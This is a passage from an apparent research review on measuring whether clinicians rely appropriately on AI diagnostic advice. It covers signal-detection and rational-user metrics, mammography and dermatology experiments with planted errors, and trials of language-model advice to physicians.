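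Under an information standard, a clinician could also justify almost any override by claiming to have feared a small risk. Researchers can check such claims over many cases. If a radiologist recalls women at a stated risk of 2% and about two in every 100 have cancer, the radiologist's estimates were sound. If only one in 1,000 does, the recalls were a mistake by either standard.

### Discernment and suspicion

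A clinician can catch many of an AI's errors by being good at spotting them or by rejecting a lot of advice. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from background noise, separates the two. Treat wrong advice as the signal and rejection as the response to it. For a clinician who rejects 70% of wrong advice and 10% of correct advice:

sensitivity d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.10) = 0.52 + 1.28 ≈ 1.81

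criterion c = −½ × [z(0.70) + z(0.10)] ≈ 0.38

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the clinician tells wrong advice from correct advice, and it is zero when the clinician can't tell them apart. The criterion (c) reflects how suspicious the clinician is of advice in general. It is positive when the clinician is reluctant to reject advice and negative when the clinician rejects it readily.

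| Clinician | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| B | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

Clinician B rejects more incorrect advice than A but is no better at telling it from correct advice. In a study that tested only responses to incorrect advice, B would score as high as C.

How suspicious a clinician should be depends on how often the advice is right and on what each kind of mistake costs. In the standard version of the theory, the best criterion is:

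best c = ln[(correct advice / wrong advice) × (cost of rejecting correct advice / cost of accepting wrong advice)] / d′

With an AI that is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, clinician A's final decisions are 88% accurate and B's are 72% accurate, both worse than the AI alone. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally harmful, the best threshold c for a clinician with their sensitivity is ln(9)/1.81, or about 1.2. A clinician using that threshold would reject only 38% of wrong advice and just under 2% of correct advice, and would be right 92% of the time. If accepting wrong advice is nine times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, the best c falls to zero, which means rejecting 82% of wrong advice and 18% of correct advice. A low rate of catching errors can therefore be appropriate when the two mistakes are equally harmful, but dangerous when accepting wrong advice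 is much worse.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection to ten datasets, four of them from doctors judging skin lesions or colonoscopy images. When correct advice contradicted people's first answer, they adopted it 34% of the time. When wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer, they kept their answer 80% of the time. With wrong advice as the signal, these averages give a d′ of only 0.43 and a c of −0.63. (The paper treats following correct advice as the signal, which reverses the sign of c.) The negative c means that people tended to reject advice that contradicted them, whether or not it was right. The AI was right in 21 of every 34 such disagreements, so accepting all of the contradicting advice would have produced 21 correct answers, compared with the about 17 or 18 that people actually got.

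Berger and colleagues compared this with an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person, who also doesn't see the AI's advice, settles any disagreement. The second arrangement was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time and rejected a wrong one only 47% of the time. Scored in the same way, these rates give a d′ of 0.48, hardly better than before, and a c of 0.31. Nearly all the improvement came from siding with the AI more often.

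*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applied the theory to people's judgments of the cases themselves. It found that accuracy was similar across system designs, but people who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding. Expertise did not prevent this shift.

Signal detection still requires a reference standard, since someone has to decide which advice was wrong. It also works badly when the advice contains few errors. If a clinician rejects all five planted errors, the rejection rate is 100% and its z-score is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the rate before calculating d′.

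### A rational user of the same information

Guo and colleagues measure people against an ideal decision-maker with the same information. This rational user sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each tends to be right on cases of that kind, and chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff. Four quantities are needed:

- R₀, the payoff from always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better on average
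- R, the rational user's payoff
- Rₘ, the rational user's payoff if forced to choose the AI's answer in as many disagreements as the real people did
- B, the payoff that the real people achieved

Two kinds of loss follow:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from accepting advice at the wrong overall rate, and discrimination loss comes from accepting it in the wrong cases.

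The 200 invented X-ray cases used earlier to define the reliance rates can illustrate this. The clinician and the AI disagreed in 60 of them, and the AI was right in 40 of those. Suppose 30 of the 60 images were sharp, and the AI was right about 27 of them. The other 30 were blurred, and the clinician was right about 17 of them. A rational user who knows this pattern follows the AI on sharp images and the clinician on blurred ones, and gets 44 of the 60 right. Adding the 120 cases in which both were right makes 164 correct decisions, compared with 160 for always following the AI and 159 for the clinicians in the example.

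They switched to the AI's answer 33 times, and the rational user does so 30 times. Being forced to switch three more times would cost the rational user only 0.4 of a correct decision on average, so the reliance loss is 0.4/4, or 10%. The remaining 4.6 decisions were lost by switching in the wrong cases, a discrimination loss of 115%. (The losses add up to more than 100% because the clinicians did worse than the AI alone.)

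These clinicians look too sceptical by the outcome standard, because they rejected correct advice 14 times and gave up a right answer for a wrong one only seven times. But they slightly over-rely under Guo and colleagues' definition, because they switch more often than the rational user. Neither label does much to help improve their decisions. Persuading them to accept all of the advice would gain one correct decision in 200, while teaching them which images to doubt could gain five.

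Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments with people recruited online. The first used questions from a law-school entrance test, and the original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than a rational user would, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In the second, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational user would have gained almost nothing by considering the participants' judgments as well, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together. In the third, on predicting re-arrest, giving an answer before seeing the advice brought people's acceptance rate closer to the ideal but made them slightly worse at choosing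 which advice to accept.

The rational user's payoff is hard to estimate when no two cases are alike. In their main calculations, Guo and colleagues treat the recorded outcomes as if the rational user could have foreseen them, which overestimates that payoff and returns to the outcome standard. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases and reached the same conclusions. Estimating the payoff in a hospital would be harder still, because a clinician at the bedside knows things about the patient that nobody wrote down. The framework also allows only two choices, the person's answer or the AI's.

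### Whether acceptance is the right thing to measure

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers focus too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task (TRAP). Clinicians often take one part of a recommendation and leave the rest. Experiments tend to present the AI as a second opinion, although a hospital may use it as a bedside alert or show its advice after the clinician has placed the order, when it is no longer needed. Clinicians also use systems in ways the designers did not plan, such as showing the AI's explanations to patients or using them to justify a decision to colleagues.

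Several well-known studies report that incorrect AI diagnoses mislead clinicians. Sivaraman and colleagues reply that such a diagnosis may still prompt a clinician to run a test or arrange an early follow-up, which might help the patient.

That is possible, but they do not measure how often it happens. Unneeded tests also have downsides. A study can avoid part of the problem by scoring the decision that matters to the patient, such as whether to biopsy in the Danish thyroid experiment. When the decision really is yes or no, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram, studies still need to count the wrong "normal" labels that clinicians accept. Sivaraman and colleagues do not want to abandon these measures entirely, but they ask for more realistic experiments, in which radiologists, for instance, write their diagnosis as free text as they would for a real patient.

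### Several defensible treatments

Judging whether a clinician used AI advice appropriately is harder when experts would accept more than one answer. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied treatment for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors can give fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors) or drugs that remove excess fluid (diuretics), and guidelines often do not settle which to give or when. Twenty-five physicians in specialist training each thought aloud while planning treatment for four patients from real intensive-care records, three with an AI display and one without. Depending on the display, they saw unusual features of the case, the predicted risk, what clinicians had done for similar patients, or a recommended plan.

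Some physicians simply agreed or disagreed with the AI, but many responses did neither. When the AI recommended adding a second vasopressor, one physician decided to give fluids first and add the drug only if the patient did not respond. Sivaraman and colleagues call this *adaptation*. Another physician disagreed with a recommendation to withhold vasopressors. While working out why, the physician thought of a possible diagnosis, kidney failure caused by liver disease, that supported giving them. When the AI showed no meaningful difference in predicted deaths between treatments, some physicians felt reassured that their usual practice was reasonable.

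Advice could also influence physicians in ways that an acceptance rate would miss. One patient needed increasing amounts of oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned diuretics, 12 considered giving them and nine did. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. With so few physicians in the comparison group, the difference could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether diuretics were the better choice. The doctors who originally treated the patient gave no fluids and continued several vasopressors, but their decision is not a reference standard.

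Even when several treatment plans are defensible, others may not be. Sivaraman and colleagues note that some sepsis treatments have lower death rates than others, although a clinician may be unable to tell which is best for a particular patient. One physician objected that a displayed plan would lower the patient's blood pressure to a fatal level. A panel could therefore list the acceptable plans for each patient in advance, and researchers could count how often advice moves clinicians' choices onto or off that list. Adapting a recommendation would count as appropriate if the resulting plan was on the list. This method cannot rank the plans on the list, and panel members may disagree about which plans belong there.

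### When the AI is usually better

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026), commenting on a trial of language-model advice to physicians, propose a four-zone framework. Whether a clinician should defer to the AI, scrutinise it or collaborate with it depends on which of them is more accurate and whether their errors overlap. The more accurate one's answer is the better default, but the other can add more when their errors overlap less, since a clinician who is wrong whenever the AI is wrong cannot correct it.

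*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes how a hospital could check, before adopting a language model, how often the model and its clinicians misdiagnose the same cases. Clinicians and the model separately diagnose a set of cases from the same information, and the hospital counts how often both are right, only one is wrong, or both are wrong. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%, so the clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. The example's 1.5% is about twice that, so the model is a weaker safeguard than its accuracy suggests.

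Clinicians and AI may make the same errors because some cases are hard for both. Amoei and colleagues cite a mammography study in which cancers that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI. Overlap can also grow once the clinician and the model interact. In one trial they cite, the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. Showing that errors are independent takes a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected rate. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and model with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits.

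In a study announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the company's MAI-DxO system started with a patient's complaint, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with access to reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the hard cases, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, so much of this ability does not depend on MAI-DxO.

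Accuracy figures alone do not determine how much the AI's and physicians' errors overlap, but they limit the possible range. The table treats the physicians' average accuracy as that of a single clinician and covers only cases in which the AI or the clinician is right, but not both.

| How errors overlap | AI is the one that is right, very hard cases | AI is the one that is right, emergency cases |
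|---|---|---|
| Clinician is right whenever the AI is wrong | 79% | 73% |
| Errors are independent | 90% | 82% |
| Clinician is wrong whenever the AI is wrong | 100% | 100% |

Even under the assumption most favourable to the clinician, the AI is right in about three-quarters or more of these disagreements. A physician who knows only that the AI disagrees with them should therefore usually prefer its diagnosis. Rejecting it requires specific evidence. If errors are independent, the odds on a very hard case are about nine to one in the AI's favour, so the physician needs a finding that supports their own diagnosis more than nine times as strongly as the AI's. A sign the physician noticed during a physical examination but never entered in the record might be enough.

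Recognising wrong advice is also less useful when the clinician has nothing better to replace it with. Suppose clinician A, who rejects 70% of wrong advice and 10% of correct advice, worked with MAI-DxO on the very hard cases. If A replaced each rejected diagnosis with their own, and was right in 36.1% of the cases where the AI was wrong, final accuracy would be:

0.832 × 0.90 + 0.168 × 0.70 × 0.361 ≈ 0.791

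That is about four points below the AI alone, despite A's good sensitivity. If A instead sent the rejected cases, about 20% of the total, to a specialist who could also reinstate the AI's diagnosis, final accuracy would exceed the AI's as long as the specialist was right in more than about 41% of them. So when the AI is usually better than the clinician, an appropriate rejection will more often mean ordering another test or asking a colleague than substituting one's own answer. As in the mammogram example, a diagnosis that is probably right may also leave enough risk of something worse to justify a further test.

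The AI's advantage depends on whom it is compared with. UA.News notes that cases as complex as the journal's are usually handled by specialists or teams, who were not tested. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes an earlier study of emergency cases in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and physicians did so in 55%. If their errors were independent, that AI would be right in only 62% of the disagreements in which one side was right, so a clinician could justify rejecting its advice on much weaker evidence. People do not seem to adjust well for the size of the advantage. Berger and colleagues found no consistent sign that less accurate people, who had more to gain from advice, were more willing to take it.

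The reference diagnoses in Microsoft's emergency cases were uncertain. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the source records for these cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If uncorrected records contain mistakes at a similar rate, some of the AI's apparent errors were correct diagnoses, and a study that used those records to grade clinicians would count some justified rejections of AI advice as under-reliance.

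## Experiments with systems that read images or classify patients

Experimenters can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing cases with a well-established answer and deciding in advance which cases will come with incorrect advice. They mostly use medical images, which clinicians can judge on a screen. In many of these experiments, the researchers prepare the advice themselves instead of running an AI.

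### Two designs and planted errors

In a *clinician-first* design, the clinician answers alone, sees the AI's advice and answers again. The first answer is the initial decision that RAIR, RSR and the three-digit codes need. In an *AI-first* design, as in many clinics, the clinician sees the case and the advice together and answers once, so there is no initial decision to record. If clinicians also read the cases without AI, researchers can at least compare against an average.

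Both designs need enough wrong advice to study. A clinician who reads 40 images with a system that is wrong 5% of the time will see about two mistakes, too few to estimate how often the clinician catches them. Researchers therefore add *planted errors*, often in 20% to 30% of cases.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. Errors planted at random fall on easy cases as well as hard ones, and clinicians are more likely to notice them on easy cases. Researchers also choose how wrong the advice is, and a small mistake is easier to accept than an obvious one.

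### Radiologists who followed wrong advice

The best-known AI-first experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. They gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides the next step in care. The system suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms and a wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40.

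The table combines their results with the group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) and the average years of experience from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Radiologists | Number | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
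| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced radiologist correctly categorized two or three of the 12 mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion, and a very experienced radiologist correctly categorized five or six.

The drop of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced radiologists does not measure the harm done by wrong advice. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that the radiologists never read the mammograms without AI. Correct suggestions probably helped the inexperienced group reach 79.7% accuracy, so their unaided accuracy may have been well below that. BI-RADS also has several categories, so some of the radiologists' wrong answers may have differed from the AI's.

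A 2026 experiment includes the comparison with reading without AI that the 2023 experiment lacked. It used 60 mammograms, including 14 with a cancer that the AI missed and 14 with a false alarm, according to Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. When the AI missed the cancer, readers found a median of 39% of cancers, compared with 71% without AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Finding a cancer is a different task from choosing a BI-RADS category, so these figures don't measure the harm in the 2023 experiment, but they make it hard to argue that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were simply difficult ones.

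### Dermatologists who ignored correct advice

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) used a clinician-first design and found nearly the opposite problem. They recruited 223 dermatologists, mostly through one email to members of the German professional association. Each dermatologist judged 24 skin lesions by moving a slider between "definitely benign" (0) and "definitely malignant" (100). The AI's rating then appeared beside theirs, and they could move the slider again. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and planted errors in its ratings for five of the 24 cases.

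They published the counts for all eight reliance patterns, which few studies do:

| Code | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both right, dermatologist stays right | 2,847 |
| 110 | Both right, dermatologist changes to a wrong answer | 6 |
| 101 | Dermatologist right, AI wrong, dermatologist holds | 487 |
| 100 | Dermatologist right, AI wrong, dermatologist switches | 82 |
| 011 | Dermatologist wrong, AI right, dermatologist switches | 139 |
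| 010 | Dermatologist wrong, AI right, dermatologist holds | 1,245 |
| 001 | Both wrong, dermatologist changes to the right answer | 3 |
| 000 | Both wrong, dermatologist stays wrong | 543 |

When the dermatologists were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (RAIR 10.04%). When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (RSR 85.6%). They were right in 63.9% of all cases before the advice and 64.9% after it. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right in 79.2%.

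When the AI contradicted them, they were slightly more likely to follow it if it was wrong. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 14.4% of the cases where they could have, and a wrong answer for the AI's right one in only 10.0%. Their high RSR therefore does not mean that they were good at recognising bad advice. Küper and colleagues report, by contrast, that dermatologists relied more on correct advice, but the difference was tiny, and they measured reliance by the weight of advice over all cases.

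The most likely explanation is that the five lesions with planted errors happened to be harder. Before seeing any advice, dermatologists were right about 51% of the time on those lesions and 67% on the others, and people are easier to sway when they are unsure. Küper and colleagues picked the five at random and list the possible difference in difficulty as a limitation.

The scoring also lowers RAIR. An answer counted as correct only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. If a dermatologist rated a melanoma at 30, saw the AI's rating of 80 and moved to 58, the case counts as keeping a wrong answer, even though the dermatologist moved more than halfway to the AI's rating. Such partial moves cannot have been very common, though, because the average weight of advice was only about 0.1.

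### Why the two experiments point in opposite directions

The results differ partly because Küper and colleagues recorded answers both before and after the advice, while Dratsch and colleagues recorded only final answers. The dermatologists' final answers were right in 70.5% of cases when the advice was correct and 43.9% when it was wrong, but 16 points of this 27-point gap were already present in their first answers. Without the first answers, the gap would have looked like strong automation bias. The 43.9% is also close to the 45.5% for the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, who had about the same average experience as the dermatologists.

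Uneven difficulty alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 60 points, so anchoring on a first answer may also have played a part. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane that used both orders. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's BI-RADS-like recommendations by one category. When the AI's recommendation came first, radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When the recommendation came second, they changed a correct first answer to match the altered advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

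So answering first did not make these radiologists less willing to follow the advice. The two rates are not fully comparable, because only the first can include mistakes that the radiologist would have made anyway. With only 180 readings for each rate, all from the same six people, the experiment could also have missed a true difference of ten percentage points. But both rates are more than double the 14.4% among the dermatologists, which suggests that the order of the answers is not the main reason for the dermatologists' resistance.

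The first ten mammograms may matter more. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, points out that these cases built up the system's credibility before it made any mistakes. The dermatologists had no error-free run of cases at the start. They knew from the beginning that the AI was wrong in one case out of five, and a mistake could come at any point. The overall error rate is less likely to be the explanation, because the radiologists' system was wrong more often (12 times in 40) than the dermatologists' (five in 24), which should have made the radiologists more suspicious if they noticed.

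The tasks differ too. A radiologist choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories may see little reason to resist advice that differs by one category, while calling a lesion benign or malignant is a more definite commitment. Even within one experiment, the result can depend on which decision is scored. In a simulation with trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), wrong AI estimates did not significantly lower the accuracy of BI-RADS categories. But in 19.4% of the cases where trainees chose the correct category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow it.

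The experiments of Dratsch and Küper differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them cannot settle which one mattered.

### Four kinds of diagnosis in Milan

The four studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed were all clinician-first and share one set of measures, so they are a little easier to compare. Radiologists looked for knee injuries on MRI scans, doctors diagnosed heart rhythms from ECGs, orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and gastroenterologists judged short endoscopy videos. Only the X-ray study used a working model. In the others, the researchers set the AI's accuracy. The studies cover more than 15,000 decisions. The four groups add up to 314 clinicians, but the paper's stated total is 330.

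The published results do not include RAIR or RSR, but both can be approximated from the bias indices and the number of switches.

| Study | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Final agreement with AI | Influence index | Self-anchoring bias | RAIR (approx.) | RSR (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 274 | 80% | 81% | 0.13 | 1.90 | 35% | 82% |
| X-ray | 7 | 78% | 72% | 0.27 | 0.20 | 81% | 82% |
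| ECG | 21 | 70% | 79% | 0.18 | 0.96 | 51% | 76% |
| MRI | 12 | 80% | 71% | 0.00 | 6.94 | 14% | 98% |

Agreement varies by only ten percentage points across the four studies, but RAIR ranges from 14% to 81%. The orthopaedists and the MRI radiologists agreed with the AI about equally often, but when they were initially wrong and the AI was right, the orthopaedists usually switched to its answer and the radiologists rarely did.

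The X-ray result is much less certain than it appears in the table. Seven orthopaedists read 12 images each, 84 readings in all, and the RAIR of 81% is based on about 16 of them. The MRI study had 1,440 readings, so its strong self-anchoring is unlikely to be due to chance. However, its overall influence index of zero is hard to reconcile with the paper's own breakdown by experience, confidence and skill, in which every subgroup of radiologists has a positive index, between 0.03 and 0.18.

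The MRI radiologists had little to gain from accepting all of the AI's advice. They were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI 80%, so when they disagreed, the AI was right only slightly more often. Accepting everything would have raised their accuracy by about one percentage point, and judging by the published figures for changed answers, they gained about that much anyway. Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists overlooked correct advice too often, and suggest an information campaign about what the technology can do. This suggestion may be mistaken, because to do much better the radiologists would have had to learn which advice to accept, and being told that the AI is good would not teach them that. The ECG readers had far more to gain, since they were right only 56% of the time unaided and the AI 70%.

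Heatmaps showing which image areas most influenced the AI did not have a consistent effect either. In Pesapane's study, they roughly halved the share of altered advice that radiologists followed, to 17.8% when the AI came first and 17.2% when it came second. But all six radiologists did the heatmap session last, after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In the MRI study, which showed heatmaps in half of the cases, specialists who agreed with the AI on a case were wrong 15% of the time with heatmaps and 7% without.

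Cabitza and colleagues extended the work to six diagnostic settings with over 300 medical professionals, again asking clinicians to answer before they saw the advice. Advice raised accuracy by two percentage points on average, and under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. These results are not independent confirmation, because the settings include the same four kinds of task. Still, together with the results from dermatologists, they give good reason to doubt that blind acceptance is the usual failure. Clinicians who have already formed an opinion often keep it when they should accept the advice.

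### Differences between individual clinicians

The average result in a study can also differ from every participant's own result. In the third stage of the fetal-age experiment by Nicolson and colleagues, the ten clinicians saw the model's estimate along with an explanation made of similar images and heatmaps. They judged 65 images in each stage.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw an explanation, though the second drop could be due to chance. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of estimates in the second stage and 69.2% in the third. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

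In the second stage, agreement with the model averaged 70%, but one clinician agreed with it 29% of the time and two agreed every time. When explanations were added, one clinician's agreement rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians made larger errors with explanations than without them. Nicolson and colleagues looked for factors that predicted who benefited, such as age, clinical experience or earlier opinions of AI, and found none. The clinicians who improved tended to say afterwards that the explanations had helped, but a hospital can't use that to decide in advance who should see the explanations.

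With ten participants, the study could have detected only a very strong predictor. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure a fetus rather than judge its age by eye. This may be why they moved about two-thirds of the way towards the model's estimate, while the dermatologists, whose task was central to their work, moved about a tenth of the way.

### Physicians who could see the results

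In all of these experiments, clinicians judged the advice without finding out after each case whether it was right. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether such feedback would help physicians recognize a bad system, in two experiments with 223 physicians.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

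| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

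In the first experiment, physicians' belief in the label produced results that seemed to confirm it. They treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the "low sensitivity" patients, so on average about 19 patients recovered in the first group and 14 in the second. Anyone who looked only at recoveries would have concluded that the label was right. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, and the "highly sensitive" group contained only about three untreated patients. Because physicians believed the label, about five more patients stayed ill in the "low sensitivity" group than in the other.

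That explanation fails for the second experiment, where 70% of both groups recovered whatever the physician did. Physicians still rated the useless drug at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the other group. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, so physicians may have been reporting how many treated patients got better and ignoring how many would have recovered anyway. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality. It would lead people to overrate a useless drug even without AI, but the 20-point difference between the groups came from the labels.

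It is less clear that the use of AI mattered. The same team had found the same pattern among anonymous internet users whose labels were not described as coming from an AI, and neither new experiment included a group with labels from a human source. Only the first experiment included ratings of the AI's reliability, and physicians who rated it as more reliable were no more influenced by its labels than the others. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system may have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and doctors learn to follow established classifications. But even a physician who trusted the labels at first had 60 outcomes to learn from. The experiments are fairly strong evidence that a hospital can't count on its doctors to notice a faulty classification just because they see what happens to their patients.

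### What these designs leave out

The rates in these experiments do not carry over to a clinic, partly because the advice there is wrong at a different rate. If inexperienced radiologists kept the accuracies that Dratsch and colleagues measured for correct and incorrect advice, they would be right in 61.7% of cases with a system that errs 30% of the time, and in 76.7% with one that errs 5% of the time. But their accuracy might change if rarer errors make them less watchful. A study with planted errors may then overstate the total harm while understating the chance that any single error gets through.

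The mix of patients is just as artificial. Half of the mammograms in Pesapane's study showed cancer. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants that Sánchez reviews, radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women with standard reading and 6.4 with AI support. Radiologists who expect cancer in every second scan probably treat a "normal" label differently from those who expect it in one out of 150 or 200. The trial also shows that AI support can help radiologists find more cancers overall, even if they are easily misled when it is wrong.

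Another limitation is that the dermatologists judged photographs without a medical history and could not examine the skin or order a biopsy. *Do as AI say*, an earlier web-based experiment with only eight cases, lists similar limits. Participants face no real risk if they answer wrongly, and they have no colleagues to consult or other patients waiting. It isn't clear how these omissions affect the results, since responsibility for a patient might make clinicians check advice more carefully and a long queue might make them check it less.

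*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) found no experiment that gave sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning. The Danish thyroid experiment used live scanning, but its wrong labels were the software's own errors rather than deliberate ones.

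## Experiments with language models that advise physicians

In the image experiments, the advice was usually a single label or score, so a clinician's final answer either agreed with it or did not. A language model's advice can run to several paragraphs. Suppose a physician describes a woman with a fever and a new heart murmur. The model's reply gives endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, as the probable diagnosis and lists two other possibilities. Its advice is to start antibiotics at once, then take blood cultures and order an ultrasound of the heart. The physician agrees with the diagnosis and orders the ultrasound, but takes the cultures before giving antibiotics because the drugs can stop bacteria from growing in the cultures.

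A study that recorded only the diagnosis would count this as acceptance. But the physician also corrected a mistake in the plan, which is an appropriate rejection, and a single code for the case can't show both.

### Scoring an answer with many parts

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, point out that a second opinion can change the treatment, reveal missing information or draw attention to a risk without changing the diagnosis. They cite research on second opinions from human doctors, which changed treatment more often than diagnosis in some settings. It was not always possible to tell which opinion was more accurate. Their benchmark therefore scores a model's factual accuracy, reasoning, management plan and safety separately from its diagnosis.

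Trials with physicians have mostly graded the whole written answer. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, devised a grid for this. The physician reads a vignette, which is a written description of a case, and lists three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each. The physician then chooses the most likely diagnosis and proposes up to three next steps. Graders award up to 19 points:

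| Part of the answer | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support them | 6 |
| Findings that count against them | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

A physician who accepts a wrong final diagnosis from the model can still score 17 out of 19 (89%), and one who gets the diagnosis right but explains it poorly may score lower. The grid gives credit for good reasoning, as Goh and colleagues intended, but the total score shows very little about which advice the physician accepted.

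Physicians also decide whether to ask the model anything and how to phrase the question. Lopez and colleagues found that what a clinician types changes the answer, so two physicians with the same case may receive different advice. Researchers need the chat transcripts to know what each physician saw. If a physician never opens the chat, their final answer may look like a rejection of the model's advice even though they never saw any.

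### Access to GPT-4

Goh and colleagues ran their trial in late 2023 with 50 physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All of them could use conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The estimated difference was two percentage points (95% interval −4 to 8), so the trial did not show a benefit but did not rule out a modest one.

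GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Goh and colleagues estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but this estimate is imprecise (2 to 30 points) because they ran the model on only six cases, three times each. GPT-4 alone also benefited from a prompt the researchers had refined, while the physicians who used it wrote their own.

All 22 physicians with a surviving transcript had used GPT-4, so lack of use does not explain the result. They may have asked questions that produced worse answers, or received good answers and not used them. The scores don't show which happened, and RAIR and RSR can't be calculated because the physicians gave no initial answers.

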